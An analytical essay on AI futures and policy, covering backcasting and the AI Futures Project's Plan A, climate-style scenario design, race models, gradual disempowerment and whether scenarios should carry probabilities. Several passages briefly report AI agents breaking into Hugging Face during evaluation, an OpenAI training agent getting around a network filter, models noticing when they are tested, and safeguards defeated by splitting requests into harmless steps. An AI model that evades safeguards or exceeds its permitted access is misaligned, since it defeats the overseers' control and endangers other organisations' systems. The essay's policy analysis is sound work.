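Backcasting means choosing a desirable future and reasoning backwards to the present. John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, proposed the name in 1982. At the time, energy forecasters usually projected demand for power, and planners then asked how to supply it. Robinson wanted analysts to describe an energy system worth having and work out how to get there. An analyst might start with a country that burns no coal in 2060, ask which power stations it must have opened by 2050, then ask who must have paid for them by 2040. If the steps can be traced back to the present, the government has a dated list of what to do; otherwise, either the goal or its date has to change.

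The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is close to an example of backcasting for AI. It starts from a future the group wants and tries to work out in detail how people could reach it, although the announcement does not use the term. In the plan, the US and Chinese governments take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group published the plan in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list and a positive vision.

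In the account in Axios' *First look* (2026), superintelligence can arrive safely in 2040 only if several companies in several countries approach it slowly instead of racing in secret. They are unlikely to do so unless the US and China agree to slow down and each can verify that the other is complying. Outsiders must also be able to check the companies' safety work, so Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants the companies to disclose everything except their models' weights. All this has to begin before 2030, because superintelligence would otherwise have arrived by then.

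This future is slow only compared with *AI 2027*. The economic model behind this plan to restrain AI has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. The boom in Augmented Growth adds at most a third to the UK economy, so the plan assumes growth far beyond anything British officials are preparing for.

Backcasting can show what has to happen, in what order and by when, but not whether people will do it. The AI Futures Project's own forecast, *AI 2027*, gives a reason to doubt that they will. In it, diplomats consider a verified slowdown in December 2027 and have several technical ways to check compliance, including tamper-resistant devices that report what each chip is doing. The two governments do nothing, because neither wants to be seen as giving in and neither trusts the devices enough. *AI 2027* calls this problem political rather than technical. Plan A shows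 what the two countries could gain by overcoming it, which may help persuade them. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

Critics have concentrated on the politics too. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement admired the detail but thought the plan assumes, without saying so, that by 2028 American leaders will see AI much as AI safety researchers do. The commenter also asked why a government that feared the AI companies would not simply take them over. The newsletter Faster, Please! argues that one plainly absurd premise is enough to discredit a whole scenario.

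That rule is too strict for backcasting. If a necessary step is implausible, the analyst has learned where the plan is weakest and can look for an alternative to that step. The other steps may still be sound. Transparency about AI research, for example, could be worth having even if the US and China never reach a deal. The newsletter's rule makes more sense for a forecast, where later events depend on earlier ones.

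### How climate researchers separate policy from the rest

Climate researchers had a similar difficulty. Future emissions depend both on how societies develop and on how hard they try to cut emissions, and a scenario that mixes the two cannot show how much the effort achieved. So starting around 2010, researchers built their scenarios from separate parts.

One part is a set of concentration pathways, which describe how greenhouse gases could build up. The original four are named after the extra energy the Earth would absorb in 2100, from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre. Another is a set of five socio-economic pathways, which describe population, education, economic growth and technology. In one, countries develop sustainably, and in another they become nationalistic and cooperate little. The socio-economic pathways contain no new climate policy, so on their own they resemble the UK's AI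 scenarios.

In a 2014 paper, Elmar Kriegler and colleagues described the connecting part, which they called shared climate policy assumptions. These cover the goals of climate policy, the instruments governments use, and the obstacles they meet. One set might have every country introduce the same carbon price at once, while another might have some countries join decades late. Because research teams share the assumptions, two teams that get different results can rule out different policy assumptions as the cause.

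Because the parts are separate, a researcher can keep the society and the climate target fixed, change only the policy, and see how the cost changes. In a 2017 overview of the pathways, Keywan Riahi and colleagues reported that the cost of reaching a target depended strongly on the policy assumptions, the type of society and the strictness of the target. None of their models could get the nationalistic world down to 2.6 watts. So the method can also identify goals that policy is unlikely to achieve in a given kind of society, which a scenario without policy cannot do by itself.

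An AI version could use much of what already exists.

| Part | Climate version | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or technical level | Concentration pathways, in watts per square metre | Capability levels in 2030, such as the four OECD scenarios |
| Society | Five socio-economic pathways without new climate policy | Different levels of skills, market concentration, trust and international cooperation, without new AI policy |
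| Policy | Shared assumptions about goals, instruments and obstacles | Shared packages, such as licences for the most capable models from 2028, in the US and EU only, with weak enforcement |

The policy packages would need to separate measures that change AI's capabilities from measures that help people live with them. Climate researchers similarly distinguish mitigation, which limits warming, from adaptation, which limits the damage from a given amount of warming. Limits on the size of training runs would count as mitigation, and retraining grants as adaptation. A government with no leading AI company could still choose freely among the adaptation measures.

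Other parts of the climate design are harder to copy. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, but the effect of an AI system depends on who uses it and for what. AI capability has no accepted unit comparable to watts per square metre, and no established model calculates unemployment or cyberattacks from a measure of capability. The socio-economic pathways also leave out the economic damage from climate change, which researchers add later. AI is already changing the economy and how research is done, so it would be difficult to describe the society of 2030 first and add AI afterwards.

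Scenario writers also have less time for AI than for climate. Climate researchers spent years on a framework that looks ahead to 2100, while the Government Office for Science had to replace its first AI scenarios after three years. The office could still build a modest version by attaching three standard policy packages to each of its five scenarios, which would give it fifteen cases to compare with the originals. The comparisons would rest on expert judgement instead of models, but they would show ministers where experts expected a policy to help and where they expected no difference.

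### When readers change the story

A scenario can affect the future it describes, because the people in it can read it. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example from 1948, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A warning can also prevent what it predicts, as when drivers hear of a traffic jam and take another road.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for this. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that two countries will race to build superintelligence if she says nothing, and that each 10 points of probability she publishes will frighten them into lowering the chance by 5 points. If she publishes the figure p, the true chance becomes

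f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

If the forecaster publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30% and she is wrong, but if she publishes 40%, it falls to 40% and she is right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react. If her warning instead makes each country more afraid of losing, and every 10 points she publishes raise the chance by 2.5 points, the correct figure is 80%. Forecasters can't make this adjustment to a scenario that has no probability.

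*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, aims for predictive accuracy, but it also aims to start a conversation about how to steer towards positive futures. These aims conflict, because the disastrous ending will not come true if the steering works. If there is no race, critics may say that the forecast was wrong, and supporters may say that the warning worked. We would need to know what the people in charge did and why to decide between them.

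There is good evidence that powerful people noticed *AI 2027*. Axios reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published proposals for American regulation, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. There is much less evidence that the scenario changed any official's decisions, and none of these events shows that it did.

If AI 2027 did have an effect, it may not have been the intended one. Marcus says in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that many of the scenario's talking points have been echoed in Washington. He considers such writing practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because making very powerful AI seem imminent helps them raise money and gives more power to the companies racing hardest. He doesn't measure this influence, but the mechanism is plausible. An official who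 remembers mainly that China is two months behind, rather than that AI could kill everyone, has a reason to hurry instead of slowing down.

AI systems may also learn from scenarios, since developers train them on text from the internet. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project says that science fiction "tropes" seem to influence how real AI systems behave. A widely copied story about an AI that deceives its makers could in principle make such behaviour slightly more likely. Four of the five authors responded to this concern in "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2025.

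Government scenarios influence policy less visibly, through departmental planning. The Government Office for Science wants every department to use its scenarios as a shared baseline, so that their plans are consistent. This should stop the treasury from planning for a boom while the welfare ministry plans for mass unemployment. But if the future is one the office did not describe, every department may be unprepared for it at once.

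## How much governments and societies can change the outcome

Scenarios can't show how much policy achieves in practice, and neither can a wide range of outcomes, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Researchers who have directly addressed the question disagree about what institutions can influence. Some think institutions can choose the kinds of AI that companies build, while others think they mainly set how fast people adopt it. Two arguments are more pessimistic. The first is that competition leaves little room for caution, and the second is that institutions may serve people less as they depend on people less.

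One could accept all four arguments, at least in part. Proponents of three of them worked on the 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan were advisers, and Sayash Kapoor, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud were in the writing group. The report's conclusion that choices will shape AI is broad enough for all of them to accept.

### Choosing what to build

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that societies can steer technology as well as speed it up or slow it down. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans quotes their claim that technology "does not have a preordained direction".

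MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) starts from the premise that higher productivity does not by itself make most people better off. It points out that British peasants became no richer between 1100 and 1300, because the gains from better farming paid for cathedrals instead. In the Industrial Revolution, workers struggled for a century to get a share of the gains.

Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that the result depends on which machines companies build and on whether workers have enough power to object. A supermarket's self-checkout adds little to output, because it mostly transfers work to customers. A tool that let home carers do more for their patients would make the carers' work more valuable. In the three decades after the Second World War, the American economy automated many jobs but also created new tasks, and workers shared widely in the growth. Acemoglu and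 Johnson therefore want taxes that reward employment more than automation, and public support for a wider variety of research.

Paul Seabright, who reviewed the book in the TLS (2023), objects that almost every technology helps some workers and replaces others, and that it is hard to predict which will be which. The same language model can help a junior lawyer draft contracts and also let her firm hire fewer junior lawyers. A ministry that wants to subsidise only the helpful kind of AI may not be able to identify it. This objection has less force against tax reform, since a government can stop favouring machines over workers without predicting what any particular machine will do. Noahpinion, in *Book review*, is not convinced that innovation needs steering away from automation at all.

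Seabright also disputes the medieval history, noting that peasants' wages rose substantially after the Black Death and began to fall more than a century later because the population grew. This shows that workers can gain simply because they become scarce, even without reform. It does not refute a claim about the years up to 1300, because the plague reached Britain in 1348.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites more recent data from the United States and Denmark as evidence that institutions matter. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other work, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. But the two studies measured different things. The American study compared young people in more and less exposed jobs, while the Danish study covered workers of all ages in 11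 occupations and compared those who used chatbots with those who did not. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the methods rather than from Denmark's labour laws.

### Adopting it slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Invention may be fast, but use spreads only as fast as organisations and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. If AI follows this pattern, governments will have time to see problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that make society more resilient over attempts to restrict who can have advanced AI.

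People are adopting AI quickly, but counts of users do not show how much they have changed their work. Anthropic (2025), which has a commercial interest in the subject, reports that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier. The internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

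*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a stronger objection that highly capable AI might remove the barriers to its own adoption by learning on the job, adapting to each organisation and solving the problems that delay its use. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the factories that used them. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes a related, testable prediction that AI agents will improve suddenly once they work in environments where they can check their results reliably. It acknowledges that smooth improvement would instead support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

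In later replies, Narayanan and Kapoor have explained that a technology that is "normal" in their sense can still be important, as electricity was. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027* and who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone developed AI that could do nearly everything people can, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. The remaining dispute is mostly about how capable AI will be and when, and a minister who counts on slow adoption is taking a side in it.

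Slow adoption also does not protect against harm that happens before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still under evaluation at OpenAI, so the break-in did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting them.

### When rivals race

A company may want to be careful but fear that a rival will overtake it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which teams gain speed by neglecting safety and the first to build a powerful AI wins everything.

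In a simplified version with invented numbers, two equally capable companies each choose to be careful or hasty. Careful work makes disaster impossible, and hasty work leaves a 30% chance of it. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a hasty company always beats a careful one. Each company values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

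| Company A | Company B | Chance of disaster | A's payoff if e = 0.8 | A's payoff if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Hasty | Careful | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Careful | Hasty | 30% | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 30% | 0.42 | 0.56 |

When enmity is high (above e = 0.6 with these numbers), A does better by rushing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both rush and get 0.42, although both would get 0.60 by being careful. When enmity is lower, A prefers to be careful if B is careful (0.80 against 0.70), but still prefers to rush if B rushes. In that case the companies need a reliable way to check that the other is keeping its word, but they don't need to be forced to be careful.

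A government can also change the payoffs by penalizing haste. At high enmity, a penalty above 0.10 is enough to keep both companies careful if each expects the other to be careful. The penalty must exceed 0.28 before a company prefers to be careful even against a hasty rival.

In the full model, companies can choose any level of safety s from 0 to 1, and one may be ahead. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

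s ≤ Δ/e.

When e = 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.8 can be completely safe, but a leader with a lead of 0.2 can reach a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can increase the danger. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one in two if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to two in three if both teams know both, because teams that see they are close together neglect safety more. Governments that ask companies to be transparent should therefore care what the companies disclose, since proof that a rival is being careful can reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but proof that it is close behind can increase it.

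Bengio and colleagues describe similar pressures on real companies, which risk losing customers if they delay a model for more testing. Much of the harm from AI also falls on people who neither make nor buy it, so companies have too little reason to prevent that harm. Countries may hesitate to impose safety rules for the same reasons.

But the model assumes a single prize and treats safety only as a delay. In practice, a company that comes second can still sell its product, and one whose AI attacks a customer may lose business. Hospitals and banks may pay more for a system they can trust. The race argument shows why caution is difficult under the model's assumptions, but it doesn't establish how far those assumptions hold.

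### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) questions the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that institutions will go on serving people if they can. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and cooperation. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, the government can raise its revenue from a few AI companies and run its offices with few staff. People may still vote, but they can no longer put pressure on the government by striking, refusing to serve or withholding much tax.

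This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Firms replace workers because their competitors do, and ministries automate because it is cheaper. The changes also reinforce one another. As wages become a smaller part of the economy, wage earners have less money to spend on influencing politics, and governments have less reason to protect wages.

One objection is that people would keep their votes and legal rights, and could use AI to defend them. If AI systems do what people ask, a voter could have an adviser as good as any lobbyist's. Norway was an established democracy before it discovered its oil, and oil revenue has not made its government indifferent to its citizens. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it, so the comparison covers only part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

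I don't expect direct evidence for their argument yet, because humans still do most work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI raises only the fiscal part, warning that countries that rely on taxing labour could struggle if income shifts to the owners of capital. If the rest is right, governments should secure people's rights and their share of ownership while people still have the power to demand them.

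### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could change it easily but does not yet know what needs changing. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that change is slow and expensive.

The evidence dilemma described by Bengio and colleagues is more about what governments know than about how much the outcome depends on them, and it includes the danger of acting too early. For example, some laws require closer oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, so a model can become more capable without crossing the legal threshold.

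The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting, since it may be too late to govern well by the time the evidence exists. At the launch of its report, the UN Secretary-General told governments not to wait, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. He said that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have.

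Whether a government should wait for more evidence before adopting a rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a hypothetical rule has an even chance of working. Adopting it now gains 10 points if it works and loses 6 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 2. If the government waits two years, it will know whether the rule works and will adopt it only if it does. Waiting then gains 5k points on average, where k is the fraction of the benefit still available, so waiting is better only if k is more than 0.4. If the government could repeal a failed rule quickly and lose only 1 point, adopting it now would gain 4.5 points on average, and waiting would be better only if k were more than 0.9.

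Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A law that expires after three years unless parliament renews it would be one example. However, companies may not invest in complying with a rule they expect to lapse.

Governments can also try to get the evidence sooner. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests more realistic tests, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. All three should help, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and monitoring after release finds harms only after people are exposed to them.

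### Pledges, pauses and laws in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the race model predicts, which is that a leader can be more cautious only when its lead is larger. It also shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

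Yet six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. No law required either company to pause. The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a company rushes whatever happens, although both companies acted only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

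The pauses show that companies can stop training when they want to, but they are much weaker evidence that stopping makes AI safer. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then announced a broader pause, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards. The earlier pause evidently did not solve the problem, but there might have been more incidents, or worse ones, without it.

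A short pause also does little to slow progress. If time horizons double every four months, a complete two-week halt would leave them about 8% shorter on any later date than they would otherwise be. OpenAI paused only part of its training, so the effect was probably smaller.

In August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. In the invented race above, a penalty had to exceed 10% of the value of winning to have any effect, so this fine would not deter a company that valued winning at more than $6 billion. Losing access to European customers would deter it more.

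The EU's willingness to use its powers is less clear. Less than a week before it gained them, an amending law postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay may have been a sensible way to give companies time to prepare, but it also shows that an enacted law can change before it takes effect.

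President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. An auditor that all the companies trust might be all they need if hostility between them is low enough, but if it is high, each still has a reason to cheat.

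| Event in 2026 | Capacity to act | Willingness to act | Evidence of lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | The company can rewrite its own rules | Lower when it has no lead | The promise did not last |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | They can stop quickly | High after an incident | Weak: OpenAI had another incident within weeks |
| The EU gains enforcement powers | Considerable in its own market | Uncertain, given the delay to other duties | Too early to tell |
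| The White House accord | The government can bring companies together | The companies made promises, and the government did not make them binding | None yet |

By November, outsiders had seen inside at least one of these companies through METR's investigation at Anthropic. Such access helps close the gap between what developers and governments know. But the investigation was about the speed of research, so we cannot use its findings to judge whether the summer's pauses reduced any risk.

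These events provide the least evidence about gradual disempowerment. People ordered the pauses, signed the accord and wrote the laws, as we would expect at this stage whether or not Kulveit and colleagues are right about the long run.

### What the decisions changed

We know much more about what companies and governments have decided than about what their decisions achieved. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company will manage the risks of more capable models, and many contain "if-then" commitments, under which the company must add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. These commitments have influenced decisions. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that a new model had reached such a level.

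It is harder to say whether the safeguards prevented any harm. There are no standard external audits of the frameworks, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some better than others. Unlike the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies rarely give a number for the risk they will accept. Bengio and colleagues also considered it too early to judge the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California.

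Several imperfect safeguards together can offer much stronger protection than one. Suppose each of three safeguards stops 80% of dangerous requests. If the safeguards fail independently, only 0.8% of those requests (0.2³) get past all three. But if the same trick defeats all of them, such as splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps, as many as 20% could get through. Developers therefore need to know how often their safeguards fail together, as well as how well each one works.

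The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and says they rarely measure their effects in the real world. Some measure nothing, and others measure only inputs. For example, a company could report how many employees it had trained in AI ethics without finding out whether its products harmed fewer people. The panel worries that governance could become symbolic.

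Governments can also prepare society for the harms that safeguards fail to prevent. Bengio and colleagues divide such measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover, and adapt society for next time. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. A hospital can isolate infected computers during a cyberattack and restore its records from offline copies. Preparation in one place can fail because of a weakness in another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

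The case for these measures comes mostly from experience with other disasters, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well they work against harms from AI. Funding is also small compared with investment in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, while private investment in generative AI alone reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more, $25 billion, but the pledge covers several causes, including resilience to AI, and its effect is not yet known.

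The evidence is better where someone has followed the people affected. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that this saved thousands of patients from blindness, because an existing care network made sure they received treatment. Screening for one disease is much easier than controlling a general-purpose agent, since doctors know what to look for and can count the patients who keep their sight.

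## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Even if a minister cannot find out how well a policy works, she may still ask how likely the country is to need it. Spending on defences against runaway AI makes more sense if something like Take-Off has a 30% chance of happening than if it has a 0.1% chance. Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD decline to give probabilities for their scenarios, as does the Government Office for Science. Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, and one panel of AI experts now publishes its own probability estimates.

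### Reasons for leaving them out

Hobbs and colleagues write that the uncertainties make it difficult to forecast accurately or assign likelihoods. Any probabilities would have had to come from specialists like those they interviewed, who had little confidence in their own predictions, disagreed with one another, and thought AI might develop in ways nobody had yet considered.

The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report. It wants its scenarios to challenge officials' assumptions, and an official who reads that a scenario has a 5% chance may skip it and never discover that the department's plans fail in it. This is a good reason to withhold probabilities during the exercise, because testing plans against an unlikely scenario is still useful. It is a weaker reason to withhold them from the person who later decides how much to spend preparing for each scenario,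 since that decision depends partly on how likely the scenario is.

Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult, because probabilities add up to 100% only across futures that exclude one another and cover every case. The UK scenarios overlap, and the four OECD scenarios leave some cases out. A detailed scenario also has almost no chance of coming true exactly. In Slow Burn, for example, the AI market falls in 2028 and many young people depend on AI companions, and the chance of both happening cannot exceed the chance of either one alone.

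The technical obstacle therefore rules out a useful probability for a whole scenario, such as Slow Burn, but not for a level of capability. It is reasonable to ask how likely AI is to outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030, and the office already sorts its scenarios into three levels of capability, to which it could assign probabilities.

Both publications also hint at likelihoods. The specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected capabilities in line with the two middle scenarios. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which must make Open Frontier less likely, because that scenario has the top score for distribution and access. A careful reader can infer these likelihoods, but a summary written for a minister may leave them out.

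### Equal shares by default

Readers who get no probabilities tend to supply their own. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people assigning probabilities to a list of possibilities lean towards giving each an equal share, so their answers depend on how the list is divided up. Even professional decision analysts had this tendency.

The AI assessments divide similar ranges in different ways. A reader who treats the four OECD scenarios as equally likely would give accelerating progress a 25% chance. Bengio and colleagues merge the two lowest scenarios in their executive summary, which would raise that chance to 33%. The same reader would give Take-Off 20% as one of five UK scenarios but 33% as one of three UK levels of capability. None of these writers intended their groupings to indicate likelihood, but for a reader who weights the groups equally, the choice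 of grouping can raise the chance of the most dangerous future by a third or more.

### The quarrel over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. Their developers refused to say which were more likely and called them all equally sound. The IPCC then used them to project between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming by 2100.

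In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, a 2001 commentary in *Nature*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that the people who had built the climate scenarios, and who knew most about them, should state how strongly they believed in each and explain why. A government would respond very differently to 1.4 degrees of warming than to 5.8, he argued, so people would guess the odds if the experts didn't state them. To show how unreliable such guesses could be, he combined six of the scenarios with several estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and counted every combination equally. The chance of more than 3.5 degrees of warming came to about a quarter with one set of estimates and about two fifths with another.

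Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the leading developers, replied in the same journal two months later. They wrote that probabilities in natural science come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but that there is only one future, and it results from a long chain of social choices, each depending on earlier ones. They feared that Schneider's proposal would replace honest uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

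Nobody can measure how often the twenty-first century turns out a certain way, but insurers still price coverage for the first flight of a new rocket, and we can test forecasts of single events by grouping many of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. AI may be one of those areas, and because the forecasts looked only hours to years ahead, they are little evidence of how accurate forecasts of the distant future would be.

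Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choice is harder to answer. If the future depends on what governments do, a single probability has to include a guess about what the reader will decide. A forecaster could instead give two probabilities, one for each decision the reader might make, but such conditional forecasts are harder to produce. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that they did significantly worse on conditional ones. Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. If governments pass strict laws mainly after alarming incidents, disasters may be more common in countries with strict laws even though the laws prevent some of them.

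The lack of official likelihoods caused trouble again with the highest climate pathway, which ends at 8.5 watts per square metre. Many scientific papers and news stories presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without further effort. In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading, because the pathway required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, while existing policies pointed to around 3 degrees of warming. They wanted researchers to label it an unlikely worst case, and warned that exaggerating the danger could make people give up on cutting emissions.

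Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway later that year. Total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within 1% of it, and the three researchers considered it useful for studying risks up to the middle of the century. Their view is compatible with Hausfather and Peters' main complaint, because the pathways differ little in the early years and a great deal by 2100. A planner designing a drain to last 20 years could reasonably use the high pathway, but a journalist who used it to describe the world in 2100 should have said it was unlikely.

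An AI scenario could be misused in the same way. "Progress Continues" sounds like the default, although Hobbs and colleagues do not present it as one, and a company raising money could easily quote it as if they did. Someone opposed to regulation could do the same with "Progress Stalls". Published likelihoods would not prevent such misuse, but would make it easier to correct.

### Fixed meanings and ranges

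The IPCC has a partial remedy, which is to give ordinary words a numerical meaning. Its authors use a common scale, of which these are the main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The authors rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from very low to very high. Confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. We can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An AI expert may also give a 50% chance that progress will slow by 2030, but with low confidence, because next month's results could easily change her mind. A minister who is told only "50%" in each case cannot tell which number is likely to last.

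Probability words such as "likely" don't work well alone. When David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public read IPCC sentences, many people took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. The Government Office for Science writes that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 but gives no numerical range there, so one department may take the word to mean 60% and another 95%.

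The IPCC mostly applies its likelihood scale to how the climate will respond to given emissions and avoids rating the emissions scenarios themselves. In 2021 it came closer to rating them, noting that people now saw the highest scenarios as having a low likelihood because of recent changes in the energy sector. An AI assessment could follow the IPCC's usual practice and state how likely large job losses are at each level of capability. This would leave open how likely each level is, but would at least separate the technical forecast from the economic one.

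Experts who cannot agree on one number can also publish an interval, such as "between 5% and 30%". An interval shows how much they disagree, which an average would hide. Even a wide interval can be useful, depending on the decision, as the worked example below shows.

### What 339 experts expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the most thorough attempt so far to put numbers on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month, so it can see who changes their mind. Earlier surveys mostly questioned people who had published at AI conferences. This panel also includes economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and the institute compares their answers with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

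Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the institute's sampling lists for the four professions, or 7%, had completed a survey. Other participants came from a magazine's lists of influential people in AI or were recommended by other invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented kinds of expert, and their main conclusions did not change. But this weighting cannot correct for differences they didn't record. For example, AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer surveys.

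The panelists spent more time and were better motivated than usual. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the institute bases part of the payment on accuracy when a question's outcome can be checked.

In the first survey, in summer 2025, the experts read three descriptions of AI in 2030. They had to consider what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone used it.

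| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No freelance engineer can outperform AI |
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
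| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept, with normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
| Household robots | Make coffee slowly, with occasional help | Make coffee in any American home as well as most people | Also fix the plumbing, anywhere in the world |
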